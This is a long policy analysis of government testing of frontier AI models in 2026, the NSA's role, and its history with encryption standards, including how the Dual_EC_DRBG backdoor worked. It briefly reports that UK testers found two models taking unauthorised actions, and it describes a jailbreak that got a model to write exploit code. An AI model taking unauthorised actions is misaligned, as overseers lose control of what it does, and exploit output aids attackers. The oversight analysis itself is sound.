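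But the same government was also testing Anthropic's models. In May the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was studying Mythos Preview while government lawyers defended the supply chain risk designation in court. Those positions are compatible, since an agency may want to study a tool that it would not rely on, but they left Anthropic cooperating with one part of a department while suing another. Miller (2026) reported in *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* that the Pentagon refused to reconsider the designation in the first week of June. Anthropic's next models came out a few days after that refusal.

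### Fable 5 and Mythos 5 leave the market

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive work.

On 12 June, Anthropic received the Commerce Department's export order. It required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including Anthropic employees in the United States. The company could not check its customers' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

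The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic described the method as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. When Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including its own older Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration.

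If Anthropic is right, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they could not already get elsewhere. The company had a strong interest in reaching that conclusion, but it named the models in its comparison, so others can check it more easily. Officials could still reasonably have worried that a trick that worked on one task would work on more dangerous ones. By Anthropic's account, though, the letter did not specify the concern, and officials had provided only verbal evidence.

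It was also unclear whether the Commerce Department had the necessary legal power. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's briefing, notes that the department had long held that using cloud software remotely was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to let it control remote access, which suggests some lawmakers thought it lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

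Anthropic later reported that CAISI had examined both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI was under orders not to publish, so the public learned of this verdict from Anthropic, which benefited from it, and did not see the evidence behind it.

On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed a group of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. That figure covers only one technique, and the classifier also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

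On the day the controls ended, Anthropic promised the government expanded early access to models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and its reports on malicious users before publication, in addition to the staff and computing power. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* presented the expanded access as part of what ended the restrictions. The timing favours that interpretation, but Anthropic described its commitments as a mixture of existing work and new proposals, and did not describe the access as a condition of the models' return.

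### The review of GPT-5.6

OpenAI's next model also went through a government review, but without a formal order. Mayer Brown describes an unnamed developer that announced on 26 June that it had shown its new models' capabilities to the government. At the government's request, the developer was releasing them first to a small group of partners, and it had told officials who those partners were. The details match GPT-5.6. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government asked OpenAI to limit that model to vetted partners.

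The developer called the limited release a "short-term step" while the agencies worked out the framework that the June executive order required. The wider release of GPT-5.6 came 13 days later, on 9 July. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) also reported that Google had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release.

Constantin (2026) writes in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that by mid-July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. "Dictating" fairly describes what happened to Anthropic but may be too strong for OpenAI, which received a request. Even so, OpenAI agreed to a limited release while the government was still keeping a rival's main product off the market.

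### Have developers captured their evaluators?

An industry captures an oversight body when that body starts to serve the industry's interests instead of the public's. The case that developers have captured government evaluators rests mostly on the evaluators' dependence on them. Developers control access to their models, employ many of the people the institutes want to hire, and have written much of the public record of joint testing. They also favor government testing. In June 2026, OpenAI called on the administration to strengthen CAISI, Gizmodo reported. OpenAI may have considered CAISI an easy examiner, or it may have preferred technical staff to political appointees or intelligence agencies.

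On balance, UK AISI's record is fairly strong evidence that developers have not captured it. A captured evaluator would probably praise weak safeguards, avoid difficult tests or hide embarrassing results. UK AISI, by contrast, reported that all 22 models in its safeguard tests were vulnerable, and it named Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol when it disclosed their unauthorised actions. It did not name the 22 models, which spared individual companies some embarrassment.

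CAISI is harder to judge because its more recent assessments of American models are mostly secret. Its work on ChatGPT Agent was thorough, but outsiders cannot tell whether it has become more lenient since. Administration officials, including the National Cyber Director, ordered it to stop publishing. For now, political control is therefore a better-documented threat to CAISI's independence than capture by developers.

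### Coercion and the meaning of "voluntary"

The evidence that the US government coerced Anthropic is stronger, though mixed. A federal judge found that the Pentagon had punished the company for criticising its views on AI, but an appeals court upheld the parallel designation under another law. The export order forced a product off the market without a detailed explanation. Anthropic was still able to resist by suing the government, attacking the order publicly and refusing to drop its two restrictions on military use.

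Anthropic had already let the government test the model, so officials do not seem to have imposed the export controls to force it to accept testing. The episode showed that cooperating with evaluators does not protect a company from other parts of the government. A developer could conclude that testing is not worth the trouble, or that it needs to work even more closely with officials, as Anthropic chose to do.

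The order also gave companies a new reason to be careful about what they report. A developer that found a jailbreak in its own model might hesitate to tell the government. Nothing suggests that Amazon, which told the government about the Fable 5 jailbreak, wanted to harm Anthropic, but a less scrupulous company could exaggerate a flaw to get a competitor's model suspended.

A shared scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is would reduce both risks. Anthropic has begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover the method. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first measure. Government evaluators would need to do the scoring themselves,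 since the companies drafting the scale would benefit from low scores.

In Britain, testing has been more or less voluntary in practice. When Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, the government responded by emphasising that the two still worked together closely. American companies are also legally free to refuse, including under the 30-day access window in Trump's June order. Yet four weeks after Trump signed the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. A US developer that declines a test cannot be confident that officials won't use some other power against it.

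Companies with federal contracts or many foreign users face the most pressure, because a designation or an export order would hurt them most. A developer with neither could refuse at less risk, even if its model were just as dangerous.

Anthropic has asked for a law that would let the government block unsafe releases through a transparent process based on technical facts, with the same rules for every frontier developer. Such a law would take away some of companies' formal freedom. It could also protect them from sudden orders if it limited the government's use of export controls and other existing powers to block releases.

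## What does the NSA's record on encryption standards show?

The NSA worked through a civilian standards agency long before the 2026 executive order gave it a part in AI testing. NIST, then called the National Bureau of Standards, began setting standards in the 1970s for encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Federal agencies must follow these standards, and many banks, websites and software makers use them too. The NSA has advised on them from the start, even though part of its job is to read other people's encrypted messages.

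Outsiders have repeatedly suspected the NSA of hiding backdoors (secret ways to defeat the encryption) in standards. They were wrong about the tables inside the Data Encryption Standard, very probably right about a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG, and probably wrong about a set of elliptic curves that protect much of the web.

### The Data Encryption Standard

In 1973 the National Bureau of Standards invited proposals for an encryption method to protect unclassified government data. The bureau had little expertise of its own, so it asked the NSA to help judge the entries. Few companies replied. After a second call in 1974, the bureau chose a design from IBM that grew out of the company's work on protecting cash machines. The Data Encryption Standard (DES) became official in 1977.

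The NSA decided early on not to enter a cipher of its own. Dickie George, an NSA official who had helped evaluate DES, said in 2011 that the agency had expected people not to trust one (Route Fifty, *NSA reveals its secret*, 2011).

NSA staff disagreed about whether to help at all. According to a partly declassified internal NSA history, some feared that a good standard would spread to foreign governments, drug traffickers and terrorists. But the agency had recently discovered that the Soviet Union was listening to American government and defence industry phone calls on a large scale, and those who put protection first won. The staff then debated whether a cipher could be strong enough to resist everything except an enormous search for the key, yet weak enough for someone with very expensive equipment to attack.

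Much of the suspicion concerned the S-boxes, eight tables that DES uses to scramble data in each of its 16 rounds. IBM would not fully explain how it had chosen the numbers in them. It said the NSA had asked it to keep quiet about sensitive things learned in testing, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978). Many people concluded that the tables hid a backdoor.

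The secret was in fact an attack that the tables were good at resisting. Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, revealed that IBM's designers, of whom he was one, had known about differential cryptanalysis by 1974. In this attack, someone encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and studies how the difference changes from round to round. The attacker doesn't know the key, but it cancels out at the entrance to each table:

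(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b

Here a and b are the two inputs, k is the part of the key that DES mixes into both, and ⊕ marks where two strings of bits differ. If a table often turns a particular input difference into a particular output difference, the attacker can follow that pattern through the cipher and work out the key. IBM's designers therefore required that, for any input difference, no more than 8 of the 32 possible input pairs produce the same output difference.

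After discussions with the NSA, IBM kept this requirement secret because the attack would have worked against many other ciphers. Two Israeli researchers, Biham and Shamir, later found the attack independently. *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* shows how they used it to break an eight-round version of DES in a few minutes on a personal computer. Breaking the full 16-round version required the target's own machine to encrypt about 160 trillion messages chosen by the attacker, which Coppersmith considered infeasible.

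The NSA's share of the credit is less clear. George said "We had to change the S-boxes", whereas Coppersmith said the NSA gave technical advice to IBM's designers. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that the agency had "indirectly assisted". George and Coppersmith each had a reason to favour their own side's contribution, but both described a change that strengthened the cipher.

The NSA's influence on the key length was less benign. An attacker can always try every possible key, and each bit removed halves the number of keys to try. According to the NSA's history, the agency tried to persuade IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56. At a workshop in 1976, one scientist predicted that by 1990 a $72 million machine could try every 56-bit key within a day. The same machine would take the following times for 48-bit and 64-bit keys.

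| Key length | Number of possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 48 bits, the NSA's preference | 280 trillion | Under 6 minutes |
| 56 bits, the compromise | 72 quadrillion | 1 day |
| 64 bits, the original proposal | 18 quintillion | 256 days |

Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist who reviewed this history for NIST, knew of no technical reason for the cut, since a 64-bit version would have run just as fast. His assessment, printed in *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), a report by NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, suggests that the cut may be an early sign of the NSA's mixed motives.

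The Senate committee had investigated the suspicions in 1977 and 1978. Its public summary reported that the NSA "did not tamper with the design" and had convinced IBM that a shorter key was sufficient. The summary did not mention the request for 48 bits or the internal debate about keeping DES open to attack. Its statement about tampering was correct about the tables, but critics could not verify it, and it did little to quiet them.

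### How Dual_EC_DRBG could hide a backdoor

Software makes encryption keys with a random number generator. Many generators start from a secret number, called the state, and calculate a series of numbers that look random. Anyone who learns the state can calculate everything the generator will produce next, including the keys.

Dual_EC_DRBG, which the NSA contributed to a standard in the 2000s, does its calculations on an elliptic curve. This is a set of points with a rule for adding any two of them. A computer can quickly add a point to itself a huge number of times, but nobody knows a practical way to look at the result and work out how many times that was. The standard fixed two public points, P and Q. In each round, the generator does the following:

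1. It multiplies Q by its secret state, s, and outputs most of the digits of the resulting point's horizontal coordinate.
2. It multiplies P by s and takes the horizontal coordinate of that point as its next state.

Now suppose that the person who chose the points first picked a secret number d and set P equal to d × Q. That person can recover the point s × Q from the output and multiply it by d:

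d × (s × Q) = s × (d × Q) = s × P

The result is the point that determines the generator's next state, so anyone who knows d can predict all later output without learning s.

The same trick works with small ordinary numbers. If Q is 7 and d is 3, then P is 21. With a state of 5, the generator computes 5 × 7 = 35. Multiplying 35 by 3 gives 105, which is also 5 × 21. Anyone could find d here by dividing 21 by 7, but the equivalent calculation on an elliptic curve is infeasible.

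The generator leaves 16 bits out of each output, so someone who knows d has to try up to 65,536 possibilities and check them against the next output, which takes a computer very little time. To everyone else, the two points look ordinary. Some d connects any two such points, even points chosen innocently, so outsiders cannot tell from the standard whether anyone knows d.

### Why NIST approved it anyway

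Researchers identified the possible backdoor in 2005, while an industry committee and NIST were still drafting their standards. In 2006 others showed that the generator's output was slightly biased. Felten thought this alone should have disqualified it, but NIST kept it at the NSA's urging. Discarding more of each output would have been a simple way to fix the bias. It would also have made the backdoor impractical, because its holder would have had to guess far more missing bits.

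NIST added instructions for generating other points, but it recommended the NSA's points, and products had to include those to pass NIST's validation programme. Staff later explained that the Defense Department was already using the generator and that they had thought a backdoor unlikely. They also had less expertise in elliptic curves than in the other methods under discussion. More than 50 validated cryptographic modules eventually included Dual_EC_DRBG, and some versions of a widely sold software library from the company RSA used it by default.

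In September 2013, news organisations claimed that the NSA had used its influence over NIST to insert a backdoor into Dual_EC_DRBG, according to Computerworld's *Overreliance on the NSA led to weak crypto standard, NIST advisers find*. They were reporting on secret documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. One document described a programme to "insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems" and influence standards for public key technologies.

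The passages Felten quoted from that document set out general aims and do not name the generator, but he still judged it highly likely that the NSA had created a backdoor. The agency had chosen the points, had a programme for this purpose and had argued against a repair that would have closed the hole. This evidence is circumstantial, but an innocent explanation for all of it would be hard to find.

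Felten disagreed with people who defend such backdoors on the grounds that only the NSA can use them. He argued that every suspected backdoor in NIST's standards, if it existed, would also have made users less secure against criminals and foreign spies. With Dual_EC_DRBG, for example, anyone who stole d could have read the same traffic as the NSA.

### The 2014 review

Within days of the reports, NIST advised people to stop using Dual_EC_DRBG. It withdrew its support for the algorithm in April 2014, according to FCW's *Panel recommends NIST declare independence from NSA* (2014). It also asked its outside advisory body, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, to examine how NIST made cryptographic standards. The committee recruited seven experts, including Felten, the internet pioneer Vint Cerf and Ron Rivest, a co-inventor of the RSA cipher.

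One NIST staff member acknowledged that the agency had asked itself whether it thought there was a trapdoor, when it should have asked whether to include an algorithm that could have one. Felten agreed, and argued that including it would have been a mistake even if the NSA had been innocent, because NIST wanted people everywhere to adopt its standards and cryptographers were already avoiding this generator over the possible trapdoor.

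In July 2014 the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers, document its decisions openly and choose standards through public competitions where appropriate. It said NIST could still ask the NSA for advice but had to be able to assess that advice and reject it when warranted. Federal law requires NIST to consult the NSA, and the committee wanted NIST's leaders to seek changes to any requirement to work with the agency that hindered their independence.

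Some of the experts went further. Cerf wrote that NIST must not be subject to "any kind of coercion or veto" by the NSA. He may have been thinking of a 1989 agreement under which a joint NIST-NSA working group reviewed NIST's security methods before publication. If the agencies still disagreed after 60 days, either could refer the matter to the secretaries of defense and commerce, and NIST could not act until the dispute was settled. A 2010 revision kept the review but dropped that rule.

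NIST also promised to credit the NSA's contributions in each standard. It had not always named individual contributors before, partly because the NSA's clearance process took too long.

The experts on the review could establish how NIST had come to trust the NSA, but not what the NSA had done. NIST could not release its correspondence with the NSA until the NSA had checked it, and some documents were still unavailable when Felten wrote his assessment. Nobody from the NSA attended the experts' main meeting.

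Open competitions let outsiders attack a design before anyone depends on it. In July 2026, for instance, researchers used Claude Mythos Preview to find an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme in NIST's open search for methods that can withstand quantum computers. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explained that no working product was affected.

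### The unexplained seeds

The review also looked at elliptic curves that the NSA had generated for NIST. NIST published them in 2000 as part of a standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. One of the curves, P-256, now helps secure much of the web.

The NSA supplied a starting number, or seed, for each of the suspected curves. A hash function, which turns any input into a number that nobody can choose in advance, converted the seed into part of the curve's formula. Anyone could check this conversion, but the NSA never explained how it had picked the seeds. If it had known of a rare type of weak curve, it could have tried seeds until one produced such a curve. NIST's staff could not tell the experts in 2014 how many seeds the NSA had tried.

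The best available explanation for the seeds of NIST's elliptic curves is that Jerry Solinas, a longtime NSA employee, recalled hashing a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", but had forgotten the exact words. Solinas died in 2023, and that year the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered a bounty for the original phrase. *Bounty to Recover NIST's Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Schneier, 2023) quotes an online comment by Thomas Ptacek that the story was not enough to satisfy sceptics because NIST and the NSA had gone on to destroy their reputation in the 2000s.

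On 16 October 2026, Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) announced that one of the company's models had found the source of the seeds. They came from an ordinary random number generator that someone had started with the time on a computer's clock. For P-256, the time was 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997. Valsorda wrote his own version of the program and got the same seeds (*The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, 2026).

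This leaves very little room for a deliberate choice. Valsorda assumed, generously, that the NSA could have picked any of the roughly 63 million seconds in 1997 and 1998, and any of the first 16 suitable curves that followed. That gives about a billion options, or 30 bits of freedom. To find a weak curve that way, the agency would have needed a weakness that affects at least one curve in a billion. The finding rules out a method that the cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange described in 2017, which exploits 70 bits of freedom, or about a trillion times as many options.

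The generator produced about twice as many valid seeds as the NSA published, and Valsorda found no convincing reason why the NSA skipped the others. The origin of most of the curves' base points, where calculations begin, is also unknown, according to Owen's *What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means* (2026). These unexplained details are too small to revive the original suspicion. Most specialists had already trusted the curves because 25 years of attacks had revealed no weakness.

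### What carries over to AI testing

The NSA gave people reasons to suspect it even when it had done nothing wrong. Its silence about the DES tables protected a secret but made people suspect sabotage in a strong design for 17 years. The NIST curves stayed under suspicion for 26 years. Cook (2026) pointed out in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* that cryptographers had good reason to worry about the curves because of what the NSA had done with Dual_EC_DRBG.

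Assurances could not resolve these doubts. The Senate's assurance about the DES tables was correct, but the public could not see the evidence for it. Solinas's recollection seems to have been honest but mistaken. People could believe the later explanations because they could check them. Anthropic sells AI models and benefits from publicity about what they can do, but that did not matter because anyone can run the program and compare the seeds.

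Outside checking also has limits. Outside researchers showed that Dual_EC_DRBG could have a backdoor, which should have been enough for NIST to leave the generator out of its standard, but it took a leak to show that a backdoor was likely.

AI testing differs from setting encryption standards in several ways. A hidden flaw in a standard exposes everyone who uses it and lets the NSA read their messages. A wrong test result does harm indirectly, through the decisions that officials and developers base on it, such as giving too many people access to a dangerous model or holding back a harmless one. The agency therefore has no equally direct reason to falsify a test, though it may have other conflicts of interest.

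Errors in a test may also be easier to expose. If evaluators underrate a model's hacking ability and it then goes on sale, other testers and real attackers will soon find out what it can do. Using Dual_EC_DRBG could not have shown whether its two points were chosen to create a backdoor. Overrating a model's ability is harder to catch, since a model that officials wrongly consider too dangerous may never reach anyone who could prove them wrong.

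In other ways, AI testing is harder to check than encryption standards were. NIST published the DES tables, the two points and the seeds, so outsiders could study them for decades. The threshold for covered frontier models is classified, and a developer may replace a model within months. An explanation 17 years later would come too late to help anyone decide whether to release the model.

The two agencies' roles have also changed. The 2014 committee wanted NIST to be able to reject the NSA's advice. Under the 2026 order, the NSA's director sets the threshold and doesn't have to consult NIST about it.

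## Can an intelligence agency be a credible evaluator?

The NSA's mixed record on encryption gives outsiders a reason to be wary of it, but the agency could still be the best available judge of how well AI models hack. Supporters mostly cite its knowledge, while critics point to its spying, its control of the threshold and its secrecy.

### The case for the NSA

The best argument for NSA testing has four premises:

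1. To judge how much a model would help an attacker, an evaluator must know how real attackers work and what they can already do.
2. The NSA knows this better than other American agencies, because it watches foreign hackers and breaks into networks itself.
3. It has cleared staff and secure facilities, so it can compare a model with secret hacking tools.
4. AI developers do not pay for its work, so it can report findings they dislike.

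If all four hold, the NSA's results should be more accurate than a civilian body's and harder for companies to influence.

The NSA has been preparing for this work since 2023, when it announced its AI Security Center. Paul Nakasone, then the NSA's director, said the center would draw on foreign intelligence and contribute to evaluation methods, Quartz reported. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) calls the NSA the only federal agency with the skill and staff to attack-test the best models. That is hard to reconcile with CAISI's testing record, and with the officials who argued in August that only CAISI had the right staff. Both claims to be the only qualified agency are probably too strong. Testing a model's hacking ability takes knowledge of attacks, which the NSA has, and practice at elicitation, where CAISI has the longer public record.

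The NSA's access to secret tools is a more distinctive advantage. Policymakers need to know how much a model adds to what attackers can already do, and civilian testers can usually compare it only with public tools. Suppose that public tools can break into one of ten well-defended systems, secret government tools into five, and a new model into six. The model would let a criminal gang with only public tools break into five more systems, but would let a foreign intelligence service with tools as good as the NSA's break into only one more. A civilian tester could work out the gang's gain but not the intelligence service's. The NSA's advantage therefore matters most for judging what advanced states would gain, while much of the worry about public releases concerns people with fewer resources.

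The argument depends on the NSA's facilities being safer than they are. Edward Snowden took a large number of the agency's documents in 2013. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published some of the agency's hacking tools, and North Korean hackers used one of them, EternalBlue, in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted hospitals across Britain. A frontier model without safeguards would be at least as attractive to thieves as those documents and tools.

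Congress funds the NSA, so the agency doesn't depend on AI companies for money, but it does need their models. Parts of the agency lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 during the export dispute in June, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. If the NSA wants to keep using a company's models, it has some reason to stay on good terms with that company.

### Espionage and defence in one agency

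The case against NSA testing has three premises:

1. The NSA conducts espionage, so it gains from capable models and from software flaws that nobody else knows about.
2. Its director sets the threshold for covered frontier models and decides which models pass it.
3. Outsiders cannot see the threshold, the tests or the scores, so they could not detect a biased or mistaken decision.

If these hold, outsiders have little reason to believe the NSA's results, even when the results are correct.

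The conflict of interest already exists. Axios reported that the NSA was using Mythos Preview by April 2026. By August the agency was experimenting with versions of Mythos to test the defences of US military networks and to see how well the model could find weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Defense One attributed this to current and former officials who had spoken to the New York Times.

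On 27 August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference, "We want access to all the models". He did not say which companies the agency was talking to or whether any had given it an unreleased model. The remark shows that the NSA approaches developers as a would-be user while also helping to run the programme that examines their models. It does not show that the agency wants to turn test models into spying tools, because "access" could mean ordinary use through a company's service, a copy inside a government network, or security testing. Kosiba added that people would check the agency's use of AI against surveillance law, which might prevent illegal spying but would not correct a biased test.

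The conflict of interest could bias results in either direction. An agency that breaks into foreign networks might exaggerate the danger of a powerful model to keep it away from the people who defend those networks. It might also exaggerate because calling a model dangerous brings it into the programme that gives the government early access. But an agency that relies on a developer's goodwill might judge that developer's model too leniently.

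Defenders of the NSA can reply that it also has strong reasons to be honest. The national security systems it protects run much of the same commercial software as everyone else's, so underrating a dangerous model would also put its own networks at risk. In January 2020 it told Microsoft about a serious flaw in how Windows checked digital certificates, when it could have kept the flaw secret and used it for spying.

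Separating the NSA's testers from its hackers would reduce the conflict, but it would also weaken the best argument for using the NSA, which is that testers learn from hackers. The agency has tended to favour closer ties. In 2016 it merged its spying and defence directorates, and in 2019 it set up a Cybersecurity Directorate to bring foreign intelligence and cyber defence closer together.

### How a bias changes what a result means

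A biased evaluator can still produce useful results if outsiders know the direction of its bias. Suppose one in five models is dangerous, and an expert NSA flags 95% of the dangerous models but also half of the harmless ones, because it gains from restrictions. A less skilled but unbiased civilian tester flags 80% of the dangerous models and 10% of the harmless ones. Out of 100 models, the NSA would flag 19 dangerous ones and 40 harmless ones, so a model it flags has a 19 in 59 chance of being dangerous.

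| Evaluator | Chance that a flagged model is dangerous | Chance that a cleared model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Expert but biased towards restriction | 32% | 2% |
| Less expert and unbiased | 67% | 5% |

These numbers are invented, but the pattern holds more generally. A bias towards restriction makes the NSA's warnings less informative and its reassurances more informative, because it would clear a model only if it had found very little to worry about. If the NSA were instead lenient towards models it wanted to use, its warnings would be more informative than its reassurances. Outsiders can't correct for a bias when they don't know its direction, and the NSA has plausible reasons to lean either way.

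### What happens to the flaws a model finds

A test on real software can uncover zero-days, and someone then has to decide whether to tell the software's maker. US agencies decide this through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, where "equities" are the competing interests of the agencies involved. *It's Time for the International Community to Get Serious About Vulnerability Equities* (Charlet, Romanosky and Thompson, 2017) describes the decision as a choice between notifying the vendor and temporarily using the flaw for lawful national security purposes.

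The White House published a charter for the process in November 2017. It covers flaws that are newly discovered and not publicly known, and the main steps are as follows:

1. The agency that found the flaw submits it to a secretariat, which the NSA runs, and recommends disclosing or keeping it.
2. The secretariat notifies the other agencies. They have five business days to say whether the flaw affects their interests and whether they agree.
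3. If the agencies cannot agree, a board decides, by vote if necessary. Its members come from ten departments and agencies, including Commerce and Homeland Security.
4. If the board chooses disclosure, the agency tells the vendor, within seven business days when possible. If the board keeps the flaw secret, it looks at the decision again every year.

The board weighs how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much damage an attack could do and how valuable the flaw is for intelligence. It can also choose something between disclosure and secrecy, such as telling users how to protect themselves without describing the flaw.

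The process therefore gives civilian departments a say in what the NSA keeps. But they can only discuss flaws they hear about, and the charter allows exceptions for sensitive operations and agreements with partners. The details of those exceptions are classified. Kenway and Garcia (2021) argued in *To Patch or Not to Patch* that the process lacked enough accountability, transparency and public trust. In its unclassified report for 2023, the government said it had disclosed 39 flaws but did not say how many it had kept, so readers could not work out what share it discloses.

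The government has said little in public about how it handles flaws that an AI model finds during testing. Under the charter's definition, a new zero-day that a model found on an NSA computer should go through the process. But the exception for partner agreements could prevent that, because developers hand over unreleased models under confidentiality terms that nobody outside has seen.

It also matters whether the developer can read the test records, because it can then report any flaw its model found to the vendor. If the NSA asked developers not to log its tests, as UK AISI does, the agency might be the only organisation that knew about the flaw. Not logging makes sense as a way to protect a test, but it would then also give the agency a secret stock of zero-days.

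AI also changes how long a flaw is likely to remain secret. Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, studied more than 200 zero-days and estimated that outsiders would rediscover about 5.7% of a stockpile within a year. At that rate, a flaw has a 75% chance of lasting five years without anyone else finding it:

(1 − 0.057)^5 ≈ 0.75

If capable models raised the yearly rate to 50%, the chance would fall to about 3%. *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes this prospect. That prospect strengthens the case for disclosure, since if one model has found a flaw, the next probably can too. It could also make intelligence agencies more protective of the flaws they have left.

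Pre-deployment evaluation is especially awkward because the NSA has most to gain from keeping a software flaw secret during the same period when vendors would need to hear about it. While only the developer and the government have a model, other people are less likely to find a flaw the model has found, so the flaw is more useful for spying. Once the model goes on sale, thousands of people may find the same flaw within days, so vendors would need to be told well before the release.

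The number of flaws is another problem. Mythos Preview alone found thousands of zero-days, and a board that debates flaws one at a time could not keep up. In *After the Flood*, Daniel and Healey (2026) argue that the process must change because many more flaws are coming. Daniel knows the process well because he was President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator.

Executive Order 14409 gave the Treasury, the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA 30 days to form a separate clearinghouse for flaws found with AI, according to the Congressional Research Service. *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts thought the government had promised too much for the resulting programme, Gold Eagle, but that it could help organisations decide what to patch first. The NSA's part in the clearinghouse gives it another reason to learn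 about unpatched flaws. A published rule against passing flaws reported for repair to the agency's hackers would help, though outsiders would still have to trust the agency to follow it.

### Setting the threshold and applying it

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for covered frontier models and decides which models meet it. The order's wording leaves the second power less certain, but Tech Policy Press and Defense One also read the order as granting it. The Federation argues that this weakens the programme's credibility because nobody outside the programme has both the expertise and the authority to catch errors. It proposes that outside assessors check the NSA's work.

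Many regulators both write and apply standards. The US Food and Drug Administration decides what evidence a new medicine needs and then judges whether a company has supplied it. But much of its guidance is public, companies know why it rejected their applications, and they can challenge its decisions in court. A developer that disagrees with the NSA about a borderline model has no published standard to cite.

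The combination also makes changes hard to spot. If the NSA designated one model and not a slightly better one, an outsider couldn't tell whether it had raised the threshold, changed the tests, made a mistake or done the second developer a favour. Developers have no right to see their scores either. In a letter to two White House officials, Senator Budd, a Republican, read the order as letting the NSA's director decide whether to share them (Senator Budd's office, 2026).

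VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows them down, "like a secret regulatory regime", and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. He approves of the government's approach overall, so he had no obvious reason to make it sound sinister. But he doesn't name the models or the officials who made the decisions, and the administration might have acted on something other than NSA tests. Under the order, the review is voluntary, so a mistake by the NSA would do limited harm. If the NSA's judgement can in practice keep a product off the market, the lack of any outside check is much more serious than the order suggests.

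### The pause in cryptography research

In December 2026, news reports described the NSA intervening in AI companies' research as well as testing their models. Over the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power, according to VandeHei. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China would steal the work.

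All three companies paused their AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, according to two anonymous sources in *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Geo News. Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, and Google's nearly stopped in November. VandeHei says the administration made the request but that it is unclear whether every company complied.

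The NSA was also considering lasting restrictions, such as requiring people in the AI industry to hold a government security clearance for sensitive cryptography work, limiting what commercial users could do to find weaknesses, and demanding a "first look" at any significant code-breaking results. Reuters could not determine whether these would become formal rules or who would enforce them.

On 8 December the agency replied that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports". It said it was working with the companies against foreign intelligence services targeting their "models, research, and people", as quoted by Lotz (2026) in *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*. The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026) adds that the agency did not immediately respond to a request for further comment. The NSA did not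 say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their cryptography research, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*. It therefore disputed how its actions had been described without denying that it had made the request.

The request fits two explanations. The NSA may have wanted to give people time to replace weak encryption before details of the weaknesses spread. It may also have wanted to keep new ways of breaking codes for itself, since codebreaking is one of its main jobs. Its public behaviour supports the first explanation. On 2 December the NSA and several technology companies warned that at least one important cryptographic protocol was weaker than people had believed, and the agency then gave advice on moving to stronger encryption. VandeHei reports that the warning came sooner than even the companies had expected.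 If the NSA had only wanted to read other people's messages, it would have had little reason to hurry them towards better protection.

The "first look" is harder to defend on those grounds. If the NSA saw each result first and had no deadline to share it, it could use a weakness for months while everyone else remained exposed. A short deadline for passing results to NIST and the affected companies would allow a defensive review without giving the NSA an open-ended advantage.

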